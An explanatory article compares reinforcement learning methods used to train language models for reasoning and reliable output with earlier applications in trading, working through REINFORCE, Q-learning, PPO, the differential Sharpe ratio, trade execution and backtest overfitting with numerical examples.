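# Reinforcement learning for language model reasoning and reliable output, compared with its earlier use in trading

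## What is reinforcement learning, and what would make an answer reliable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The system gets only a score for its own choice, whereas in supervised learning it is given the correct response to every training example. Researchers began using reinforcement learning to learn trading rules in the 1990s, and it is now a main way of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reason through problems and keep their output within set limits. The two uses share most of their mathematics. They also share a difficulty, because the score stands in for something harder to measure, either profit in future markets or an answer that a reader can depend on.

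### States, actions and rewards

For example, a trader might follow a single share and decide each day whether to be long (owning the share, to gain if the price rises), short (having sold borrowed shares, to gain if it falls) or neutral. The state is the information available when the trader chooses, such as recent prices and the trader's current position. The action is one of the three positions. The reward is the day's profit or loss after trading costs. The current position belongs in the state because changing it costs money, so today's choice affects how profitable each of tomorrow's choices would be.

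A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual way to fit this into the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, and then it is a score for the whole answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up with a discount factor, γ, of 1. A reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay, so with this value a late reward counts in full.

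A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is already a policy, because its network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary and a sampling step draws the next token from them. A value function gives the total reward the learner can expect from a given state onward under its current policy. A half-written proof with an error has a lower value than a sound one, even though neither has received any reward yet.

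Adding a token to a text has one possible result, whereas the trader's next state depends on the market, so a sensible decision can lose money through bad luck. The trader gets a reward every day, but the language model may generate thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward, with no indication of which tokens contributed to it. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, that many implementations treat the entire answer as one action.

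### Raising the probability of what worked

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly. The original one is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined for networks with random outputs. After each trial, the parameters θ of the policy change by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, R the reward, b the baseline, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below. Williams proved that these updates, averaged over many trials, point in a direction that increases expected reward. The learner needs no model of how the reward is produced, so the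 same formula works whether the reward comes from a stock market or from a program that checks answers.

The update can be worked out by hand for one question and a policy with one parameter, a logit θ that sets the probability of the right answer to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In this example p starts at 0.25, so θ = −1.099. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Williams showed that the gradient term for a unit of this kind is 1 − p after a right answer and −p after a wrong one. With no baseline, the update is the reward times this term, which is 0.75 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. The policy gives the right answer a quarter of the time, so the expected gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A step of size 1 along this gradient moves θ to −0.911 and raises the probability of the right answer to about 0.287.

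In general, the expected gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 0.01 it is only 0.0099, so training makes slow progress on questions that the model almost never gets right.

Training estimates the expected gradient from individual samples, here 0.75 or 0, and the variance among them slows learning. Subtracting the baseline b from the reward reduces that variance. With b set to the average reward, 0.25, a right answer gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one gives (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The mean is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047. The mean stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so the baseline's contributions to the gradient average to zero. This holds only if the baseline does not depend on the action sampled.

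A baseline helps more when rewards share a large common part. If the right answer earned 11 and a wrong one 10, the updates without a baseline would be 8.25 and −2.5, and their mean of 0.1875 would be hard to detect amid the variation. The same problem arises in a rising market, where nearly every long position makes money and an update without a baseline would credit all of them. Williams's analysis gave no basis for choosing among baselines. The average reward is convenient but not always best. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, for example, a baseline of 0.75 would make every update exactly 0.1875.

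When the baseline b is the reward expected from the current state, the difference R − b is called the advantage. It measures how much better an action turned out than the average or predicted result. In the example, the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Many systems train a second network, called the critic, to predict the value of each state, and use that prediction as the baseline. The policy network is then called the actor. GRPO, a later method for language models, instead uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

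Williams also covered tasks in which one reward arrives after many steps. The update then adds up the gradient terms of all the steps and multiplies the sum by the same R − b. This is imprecise for a language model, because when an answer scores below the baseline, the update pushes down the probability of every token in it, including those in sound intermediate steps.

### Learning values instead of a policy

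Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, takes another route. It estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, the total reward to expect after taking that action and choosing as well as possible from then on. After each step the estimate moves part of the way toward a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Suppose the trader's estimate for going long is 0.50, the day's profit is 1, the best action tomorrow has an estimate of 0.40, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 1.36, and the estimate rises a tenth of the way toward it, to 0.586. There is no separate policy to train. The trader takes the action with the highest Q, apart from occasional random choices that keep the other estimates up to date.

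Q-learning can learn from experience generated by another policy, so old records stay useful, whereas policy gradient methods, as Lambert describes them, learn from samples that the model has recently generated. But Q-learning relies on the maximum of several estimates, which tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy. If all three positions are really worth nothing, the largest of the three estimates will still usually be above zero. A tiny change in the estimates can also switch the trader from fully long to fully short, where a policy gradient update would only shift the probabilities a little. The case for policy gradients is even stronger for language models, because the number of possible texts is so large that the same state hardly ever recurs, and a trained model already supplies a policy to start from.

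### Limiting the size of an update

Sampling is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on one batch of samples. After the first step, though, the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on the same data often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization or PPO, maximizes the average over the batch of

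min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

In this formula, A is the estimated advantage of an action, and ρ is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model generated the sample. At the start ρ is 1, and the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the range for an answer that began at probability 0.25 is 0.20 to 0.30. The step worked out above, to 0.287, stays within it. A second step of the same size on the same samples would reach about 0.33, after which the right answers in the batch would contribute no further gradient, because raising their probability would no longer raise the objective. An update can still overshoot the range, as this second step does.

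Taking the minimum of the plain and clipped terms lets training correct a probability that has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose an answer with an advantage of −1 has become more probable, from 0.25 to 0.40, as a side effect of other updates. Its ratio is 1.6, so the plain term is −1.6 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the plain term, which still has a gradient, so training can lower the answer's probability again. With the clipped term alone, the gradient would be zero and this answer would provide no correction.

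Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a collapse on one task. The best version that penalized changes to the policy instead of clipping averaged 0.74. PPO usually also trains a critic and may add a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which is a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy.

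PPO is also used in finance. RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, used it to train Aiden, a system for trade execution, which means carrying out a buy or sell order already decided on, at the best price within a time limit. Aiden's state consists of several hundred features of the market and of its own recent behavior. Its actions range in aggressiveness from doing nothing to trading immediately at the price on offer. The reward compares the prices it obtained with the market's volume-weighted average price over the whole period, so the feedback comes late, much as it does for a language model.

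### Five meanings of "reliable"

All of these methods raise expected reward. Whether that makes an answer more reliable depends on what "reliable" means. People ordinarily use the word to cover accuracy, consistency, calibration, abstention and obedience to limits, without distinguishing them.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, usually measured on a single try. Consistency is whether the answers stay correct when someone asks again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sampled six answers to each of 544 questions that most people find easy, and used them to compute two more scores: pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct, and pass^4, the chance that all four are. If five of the six answers are right, accuracy is 83%, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 33%. The five best of 18 models had an accuracy of 96% to 98%, but they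 averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on four tries at each of four closely related questions, or sixteen answers in all. Small differences in accuracy also became large ones on this stricter test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 on sixteen. The figures do not describe everyday use, because the paper selected questions that some earlier model had got wrong, but errors also compound over repeated tries in everyday use.

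Consistency can also mean getting the same result on every attempt, whether success or failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They chose this formula so that reliability would not just measure accuracy again. A high score is therefore desirable only when the success rate is also high.

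Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence would score perfectly on this measure, but its confidence wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check. Discrimination is the separate ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

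Abstention means declining to answer when the answer is unknown. It differs from refusing on safety grounds, which Kelly and colleagues counted as a failure because their questions were harmless. Only 4% of the wrong answers they collected were noncommittal.

Control of output means that an answer keeps to stated limits on its form, length, content or effort. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an answer can be the permitted length and still be entirely false. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers control of output under safety, where the quantity of interest is the probability of a violation. Rabanser and colleagues measure the share of tasks without a violation, such as a customer-service agent failing to verify a caller's identity when its rules require it.

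These qualities can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a model is asked 100 questions, with a limit of 50 words per answer. Before training, it is right every time on 54, wrong every time on 6, and declines the other 40. It assigns 90% confidence to the answers it gives. After training, it answers every question, with a 70% chance of being right on each try, and assigns 95% confidence to every answer.

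| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 54% | 70% |
| Right on four tries out of four | 54% | 24% |
| Gap between confidence and share right, when it answers | 0 points | 25 points |
| Declines to answer | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong on one try | 6% | 30% |
| Within the word limit | 80% | 99% |

Accuracy and obedience improved, and everything else got worse. The reward in the earlier worked update, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, would measure only accuracy (the first row), so the training would look like a success.

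Real models show a similar but less dramatic unevenness. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. The newer models were noticeably better calibrated and better at following rules, but only a little more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Where developers allowed it, models were set to pick their most probable token each time, but their results still varied between runs. The models differed in size, data and much else besides their reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training produced the gains.

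## How were trading policies learned by reinforcement learning?

Trading systems in the 1990s commonly used a neural network to forecast prices and a separate rule, often set by hand, to turn the forecasts into trades. *Optimal Asset Allocation Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Neuneier, 1996) combined the two steps in a policy trained with Q-learning. Neuneier argued that allocating money is a problem of control as well as prediction, because a small investor's choices affect their wealth even though they don't affect the exchange rate. Decisions on different days are linked only because trading costs money. If trading were free, an investor could pick the best asset for the next day regardless of what they already held.

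Neuneier first tested Q-learning on an artificial exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar. The dollar tended to climb from 1 mark toward 2, but the risk of a sudden fall grew as it rose. The state consisted of the exchange rate, the amount invested and its currency. Dynamic programming computes the best policy from the true probabilities, and Q-learning found the same policy without them. Under this policy, an investor already holding dollars kept them until the rate reached 1.8 or 1.9, but an investor holding marks stopped buying dollars at a lower rate, because the remaining gain had to cover the cost of the purchase.

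The second test used the DAX, the German stock index. Neuneier compared Q-learning with a policy that bought whenever a neural network forecast a daily rise in the index. Q-learning had the same market inputs, trained on data from 1986 to 1992, and finished the test period, January 1993 to October 1995, with an extra return of 25%. The two policies held shares on a similar number of days, but Q-learning changed position 115 times and the forecasting policy 344 times. Each trade cost 0.4% plus a small fixed fee. If only purchases incurred costs, as in the artificial example, making about 115 fewer of them would have saved roughly 46% of the capital. Trading less often could therefore explain the whole advantage, even if Q-learning was no better at predicting the index. In a follow-up, *Enhancing Q-Learning for Optimal Asset Allocation*, Neuneier used a single value function for many assets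 and added the investor's attitude to risk.

### Why the current position matters

Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, put the cost of trading directly into the return. For a position of one unit, and leaving out interest, the return in period t is

Rₜ = Fₜ₋₁ rₜ − δ |Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁|

F is the position (1 for long, 0 for neutral, −1 for short), r is the change in price and δ is the cost rate. The first term is the profit on the position held during the period, and the second is the cost of moving to a new one.

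Suppose the cost of trading one unit, δ, is 0.5%, and a trader expects the price to fall by 0.3% tomorrow but has no view about later days. If the trader is already short, staying short earns 0.3%. A neutral trader should stay neutral, because going short would cost 0.5% to gain 0.3%. A trader who is long should stay long and lose 0.3%, because selling would cost 0.5%, and going short would mean trading two units, for a net loss of 0.7%. The best position therefore depends on the starting position, even though the forecast is the same.

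*Knowledge Discovery for Time Series* (Saffell, 2005), a doctoral thesis that reprints parts of a 2001 article by Moody and Saffell, describes another weakness of forecasting, the "forecast bottleneck". The forecasting network may use dozens of inputs, but the trading rule usually gets only the forecast and loses the rest of the information. The network is also trained to minimize forecast errors rather than to make money. Another option is to label past data with the trades that would have been best in hindsight and train a network to copy them. These labels usually don't account for what could have been learned from the inputs at the time. The network can't reproduce the labeled trades exactly, and its own sequence of trades incurs different costs from theirs.

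### Learning to trade without a forecast

Recurrent reinforcement learning, which Moody and Wu introduced in 1997, adjusts a policy to raise a measure of trading performance directly. A simple version of the policy is

Fₜ = tanh(w · xₜ + u Fₜ₋₁ + b)

where x stands for the market inputs and w, u and b are the parameters to learn. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and its sign gives a long or short position when the system trades. The method is "recurrent" because the last position is an input to the next decision. A positive u favors staying put, which saves costs. When Saffell raised the cost rate from 0.2% to 1% on artificial prices, the trained systems traded less.

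After each period, training moves the parameters θ by

Δθ = α (dU/dRₜ) [ (dRₜ/dFₜ)(dFₜ/dθ) + (dRₜ/dFₜ₋₁)(dFₜ₋₁/dθ) ]

where U is the performance measure and α the step size. The first product in the brackets covers the new position, which affects this period's return only through the cost of changing to it. The second covers the previous position, which earned the profit or loss and also affected the cost. That position depended in turn on the one before it, so the derivative has to carry the earlier decisions forward:

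dFₜ/dθ = ∂Fₜ/∂θ + (∂Fₜ/∂Fₜ₋₁)(dFₜ₋₁/dθ)

This is a policy gradient method, but it doesn't need to sample actions as REINFORCE does. The formula for the return is known, and a small trader's position doesn't change the price, so one observed price change is enough to calculate what any position would have earned. Saffell tried adding random variation to the decisions and found little benefit, since financial data already contain so much noise.

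The difference from Q-learning is clearest in an extreme case from Saffell's thesis. Suppose that tomorrow's return is known today and trading is free. The best policy is to go long if the return is positive and short if it is negative, which a single tanh unit can represent. Q-learning has to estimate the profit from each action at every possible return, and more precise estimates need a larger network, even though the decision depends only on the return's sign. Value functions are more useful in games such as backgammon, where the result may come only at the end, than in trading, where the system gets a return every period.

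### The test on American shares, 1970 to 1994

Moody and Saffell compared the two methods on monthly data for three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, and the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The systems always held either a long position, which earned the return on shares including dividends, or a short position, which gained when shares fell and also earned twice the Treasury bill rate. The inputs were 84 financial and economic series, with the economic ones delayed by a month to allow for late publication.

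The data began in 1950 and the test ran from January 1970 to December 1994. For each test year, Moody and Saffell retrained the systems on the previous 20 years. For the recurrent system, they used the first ten of those years to adjust the parameters and the last ten to decide when to stop training. Each trade cost 0.5%. The final decisions for each method came from a majority vote among systems that had started from different random parameters, with 30 systems for the recurrent method and 10 for Q-learning.

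The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A high ratio means that returns above the risk-free rate are high relative to how much returns vary. The profit and parameter figures in the table come from Saffell's thesis, and the annual growth rates are calculated from those profits.

| | Buy and hold | Q-learning | Recurrent |
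|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized Sharpe ratio | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Total profit over 25 years | 1,348% | 3,359% | 5,860% |
| Equivalent growth per year | 11.3% | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| Parameters in each system | none | 1,052 | 17 |

Both systems were short during the oil shock of 1974, the tight money of the early 1980s and the crash of 1987. Moody and Saffell attributed most of the long-term success to avoiding large losses and earning high Treasury bill rates. The result depends heavily on a few episodes, so 300 months of data provide less evidence than they appear to.

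The comparison between the methods is also imperfect. Moody and Saffell suggested that the Q-learning system may have scored lower because it traded much more often. But it also had a smaller committee, and voting improved the results considerably. The committee was smaller because each Q-learning run took about 25 hours, compared with 10 minutes for a recurrent one. Saffell tried Q-learning networks of several sizes and found that smaller ones did worse, so there was a reason for using so many parameters.

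The most important inputs changed over the 25 years. The recurrent system depended strongly on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in the 1970s, on the trend in long-term rates in the 1980s, and on the trend in short-term rates in the early 1990s. A policy trained only once, in 1970, would not have adapted to these changes.

### A reward that takes risk into account

The Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns, so it doesn't provide a reward for a single period. Moody and his colleagues derived one that does, the differential Sharpe ratio. It uses a running average of returns, A, and a running average of squared returns, B. After each return R, both averages move a small fraction η of the way toward the new value:

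A ← A + η dA, where dA = R − A

B ← B + η dB, where dB = R² − B

With the risk-free rate left out for simplicity, the running Sharpe ratio is S = A / (B − A²)^(1/2). Differentiating it with respect to η, at η = 0, gives the reward:

D = (B dA − A dB / 2) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

D is thus the rate at which the new return raises or lowers the running Sharpe ratio.

If A is 0.01, an average return of 1%, and B is 0.0025, the standard deviation is about 4.9%. For a gain of 5%, dA is 0.04 and dB is zero, so D is about +0.85. With η = 0.01, the running ratio rises by about 0.0085, from 0.204 to 0.213. For a loss of 5%, dA is −0.06 and dB is zero, so D is about −1.28. The loss has the larger effect because it is six percentage points from the average, while the gain is only four.

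The formula can be written as D = z − S z²/2 + S/2, where z is the distance of the return from its average, measured in standard deviations. The first term rewards a high return, and the second penalizes a return far from the average in either direction. When A is positive, the penalty grows faster than the reward once the return passes B/A, which is 25% in this example, so D falls. A gain of 25% scores 2.55, but a gain of 45% scores 0.85, the same as a gain of 5%. A gain of 50% scores −0.11, the same as no return at all.

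The Sharpe ratio treats large gains as risk, so Saffell also tried a reward that counted only losses as risk. On artificial prices, the system's worst falls from a previous peak were about half as large as with the Sharpe version. Saffell then used the loss-based reward to train a system that traded pounds against dollars, using half-hourly prices from 1996. It traded about once every five hours and earned money at a rate of 15% a year in a test of about six months, though the prices in the data were quotes and may not have been available to traders.

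Taking risk into account can also increase profit. Saffell trained portfolios of three artificial assets to maximize either profit or the differential Sharpe ratio. As trading costs rose, the portfolios trained on the differential Sharpe ratio ended with more wealth on average than those trained on profit.

The reward is still in use. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses nearly the rearranged form above, without the final S/2, as its main reward for trading shares, and adds a penalty for deepening losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses the original form with η set to about 1/252 because a year has about 252 trading days. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) and *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) misprint the denominator as (A − A²)^(3/2). That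 error would cut the score for the 5% gain from 0.85 to 0.10, and the misprinted denominator is not a real number when the average return is negative.

### Carrying out an order

In trade execution, the policy chooses only how to place the order. Selling a large block at once pushes the price down, but waiting exposes the seller to other price changes. Electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of outstanding offers. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. A market order trades immediately at whatever prices are available, while a limit order sets the worst acceptable price and may have to wait.

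In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) trained policies to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares of Amazon, Qualcomm or Nvidia within two or eight minutes. They used detailed records of Nasdaq orders, with 12 months for training and 6 for testing. The state always included the time and number of shares left, and some versions added measures of market conditions. At each of four or eight decision points, the policy replaced its previous order with a new limit order for all the remaining shares. For a sale, the action was the price of this order relative to the current ask, and the reward was the money received. The policy had to trade any shares left at the deadline with a market order, however poor the price.

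Nevmyvaka and colleagues combined Q-learning with backward induction, which works out the last decision first. In an invented example, a seller has one block of shares and two chances to place a limit order before having to use a market order. Costs are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the midpoint between bid and ask. The market order costs 10. A limit order at the ask costs −2, which is a gain, and has a 45% chance of being filled. A limit order at the midpoint costs 0 and has a 60% chance.

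At the last chance, the order at the ask has an expected cost of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.55 × 10 = 4.6, while the order at the midpoint has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the midpoint is better. At the first chance, failure leads to an expected cost of 4 instead of 10. The order at the ask then has an expected cost of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.55 × 4 = 1.3 and the one at the midpoint 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the ask is better. The policies that Nevmyvaka and colleagues obtained had the same general pattern, with more aggressive prices when time was short or many shares remained.

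During training, the researchers assumed that the policy's orders had no effect on the market, so the next order book after each simulated trade came unchanged from the historical record. They could therefore reuse every moment in the data for every combination of remaining time and shares, which gave the policy far more cases to learn from than using each record once. During testing, the simulator kept the effects of the policy's trades in the order book. The other orders were still historical, though, so other traders could not react to the policy's trades.

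The benchmark was a single limit order at the best fixed price, followed by a market order for whatever remained at the deadline. When the state included only the time and shares remaining, the learned policies cut costs by 27% to 35.5% relative to this benchmark. Adding the spread, the cost of an immediate market order and the recent balance of buying and selling to the state reduced costs by a further 12.85% on average. Together these figures imply a saving of about 37% to 44%. The paper gives the overall improvement as "as much as 50%" in one place and "50% or more" in another.

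Some information helped to predict costs but did little to reduce them. The imbalance between the number of shares at the bid and at the ask predicted costs well, but using it saved only 0.13%, because the best order price was the same whatever the imbalance.

These savings are relative to a simple strategy. In *Machine Learning for Market Microstructure and High Frequency Trading*, Kearns and Nevmyvaka (2013) did not compare the policy with brokers' algorithms because those are extensively hand-tuned and can use several exchanges and special order types. They expected a mixture of learning and hand-tuning to work best in practice. They thought learning was mainly useful for fitting the details of a sensible strategy to each stock, and less so for finding surprising new strategies.

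### Larger networks

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, allowed policies to work from raw price histories and choose among more actions. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) trained policies to divide money among Bitcoin and 11 other cryptocurrencies every 30 minutes. The action was the fraction of the portfolio to hold in each currency. The state combined recent prices with the previous portfolio, for the same reason as in Moody and Saffell's system. The same small network scored each currency separately, so it could learn from all of them and could not favor one because of its older prices. The reward was the average logarithm of growth after a 0.25% commission. With logarithms, doubling the money and then halving it adds up to zero, which matches the lack of overall gain.

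In three backtests (tests on past market data) of about 50 days each, the policies multiplied the starting value, measured in Bitcoin, by 4 to 47. Their largest falls from a peak ranged from 22% to 49%. Jiang and colleagues assumed that every order went through at the last price and had no effect on the market. They chose the most heavily traded currencies to make these assumptions more realistic. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* (2024) applied the same method to shares and got only average results.

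A bank that has sold an option, a contract whose payout depends on a future price, hedges by trading related assets to offset its possible loss. In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018) trained networks to choose these trades once a day for 30 days in a simulated market with changing volatility. They minimized risk instead of maximizing profit. One version measured risk as the average loss in the worst half of outcomes, and another as the average loss in the worst 1%.

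Without trading costs, the first version performed much like the standard mathematical hedge. The second reduced extreme losses but had a larger average error. The price the bank would need to charge for the option also rose from 1.94 to 3.49, compared with a standard price of 1.69. With trading costs, the network needed its previous holdings as an input. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) follows later work that trains on real S&P 500 option data instead of a simulated market.

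Théate and Ernst (2020) continued the work on single shares in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*. They wanted to maximize the Sharpe ratio but used daily returns as the reward, which they called a relaxed version of the goal. This reward doesn't directly penalize uneven returns, so a policy can earn a high reward with a poor Sharpe ratio.

### Aiden, a system for a broker

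RBC's Aiden does the same kind of job as Nevmyvaka and colleagues' policy, but uses a neural network instead of a table of states. The network assigns a probability to each level of aggressiveness, from doing nothing to trading immediately, and the system picks a level at random according to these probabilities. A separate program then turns this choice into limit orders, so the network doesn't have to learn the details of placing them.

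Aiden's reward compares its average price with the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which gives larger trades more weight. If 1,000 shares trade at $10.00 and 3,000 at $10.20, the VWAP is $10.15. Buying at an average of $10.12 beats it by 3 cents, or about 30 basis points. A general rise in the market raises both prices, so the comparison removes much of the movement unrelated to Aiden's choices, as a baseline does in a policy gradient. The comparison is less informative for a very large order, because the order's own trades are part of the VWAP. If Aiden did all the buying in the market, its average price would equal the VWAP however badly it traded.

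Aiden's inputs describe the order book and Aiden's own recent actions. They are scaled so that the same network can handle stocks with different prices and trading volumes. No set of inputs can describe the market completely, so the network also carries information forward from one step to the next. The training method is PPO with a critic.

PPO needs a steady supply of samples from the current policy, and an untrained policy could lose a lot of money on a real exchange. RBC Borealis therefore built a simulator from historical trading data, where Aiden can train much faster than in real time. Several learning agents can trade against one another in the simulator, so Aiden faces opponents that respond to its orders, which historical records alone cannot provide. However, these agents may not behave like the traders on a real exchange.

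## Did the learned trading policies work outside their tests?

Nearly all the results come from backtests that the policies' designers ran themselves. A backtest can mislead even when it contains no mistakes, because a policy can do well by luck on a few decades of prices, and because researchers usually try many versions of a policy and report the best one. Few outsiders have tested learned trading policies, and their results are mixed. The best-documented live uses are in trade execution, where it is easier to tell whether a policy works.

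### How much luck is in a Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is only an estimate of the policy's true ratio. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the size of the error. If returns are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about

√[(1 + SR²/2q) / y]

where SR is the true annual ratio, q the number of returns per year and y the number of years tested. The SR² term is usually tiny, which leaves 1/√y. The standard error is therefore about 0.2 for a 25-year test and 1.0 for a one-year test. Daily returns are hardly better than monthly ones for this purpose. They give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return still depends mostly on where the value of the portfolio started and ended.

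Moody and Saffell's recurrent system had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.83 over 25 years, about four standard errors above zero. Its lead of 0.20 over Q-learning is only one standard error. The shorter tests provide much weaker evidence, because the standard error is about 1.4 for Saffell's six months of currency trading and 2.7 for each of Jiang and colleagues' 50-day cryptocurrency tests.

Monthly returns are often not independent. If good months tend to follow good months, annual returns vary more than they would if the months were independent, so the usual method of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 gives too high an annual ratio. Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%.

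### Picking the best of many

Suppose a researcher tests N strategies, all of them worthless, and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the ratio to expect from the winner:

[0.42 Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 Z(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

Here e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies whose true ratios are all zero, tested over one year, the expected best ratio is 0.42 × 2.33 + 0.58 × 2.68, or about 2.5. Even with ten such strategies, it is 1.57.

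A high Sharpe ratio is less likely to be luck in a longer test. With 25 years of data, the expected best ratio among 100 worthless strategies falls to about 0.5. Moody and Saffell's 0.83 is well above that, but the comparison is generous because it assumes that worthless strategies have a true ratio of zero, while simply holding shares had a ratio of 0.34 over the same period. Bailey and colleagues calculated that with five years of data, a researcher should try no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy, because beyond that the expected best ratio from worthless ones exceeds 1. Versions that make similar trades are not fully independent, so they count as fewer.

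Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, used the same reasoning to discount reported results. A Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a 0.0008 probability of arising by luck if it came from a single test. If it was the best of 200 independent tests, the probability rises to 0.15, the same as for a ratio of 0.32 from a single test. Investors often just halve a reported ratio, which Harvey and Liu considered too harsh for very high ratios and too lenient for marginal ones.

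Keeping some data back for a final test, the usual safeguard in machine learning, works less well for trading strategies. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, point out that researchers already know roughly what markets did in the period they set aside. The test result also doesn't reflect how many versions the researcher tried on that data. Competition among traders keeps the predictable part of returns small, so a short final test can easily reject a good strategy or pass a bad one.

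Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of mistaking luck for skill. In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) followed 24 calendar-based trading rules through 3,000 artificial histories in which none of the rules had any skill. Repeatedly applying an ordinary 5% significance test produced at least one false success in 94.5% of the histories. Their alternative gives each rule an imaginary stake of 1, which they bet day by day on the rule making money. A rule passes only if its stake reaches 480. If the bets have no advantage, the stake has at most a 1 in 480 chance of ever reaching that level, so the chance of a false success among 24 rules is at most 5%.

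This protection makes real edges harder to detect. In simulations where one rule had a real edge of 14.4% a year before costs, the method found it 70% of the time and typically needed about nine years of data. On real data from 2015 to 2026, none of the 24 rules passed after costs.

The way a backtest calculates returns can also distort its results. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) kept a set of portfolio decisions fixed and changed only how their returns were calculated. When each new portfolio was credited with the return from just before it could have been bought, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the ranking of strategies could reverse. Trading costs can matter even more. In *Optimized Trade Execution with Reinforcement Learning*, Rantil and Dahlén (2018) cite a portfolio that beat the market by almost 20% a year on paper, assuming trades at observed prices, but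 by only 2.5% when investors actually traded it.

### Measuring overfitting

Backtest overfitting means choosing a strategy because it fits chance patterns in past data. Bailey and colleagues define its probability as the chance that the strategy with the best results on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. To estimate it, they divide the record of every strategy's returns into blocks of time. They choose the best strategy using half of the blocks, check its rank on the other half, and repeat this for every way of dividing the blocks in half (six ways for four blocks, 3,432 for 14). The estimate is the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the other half. If every strategy is worthless, the estimate should be around 50%.

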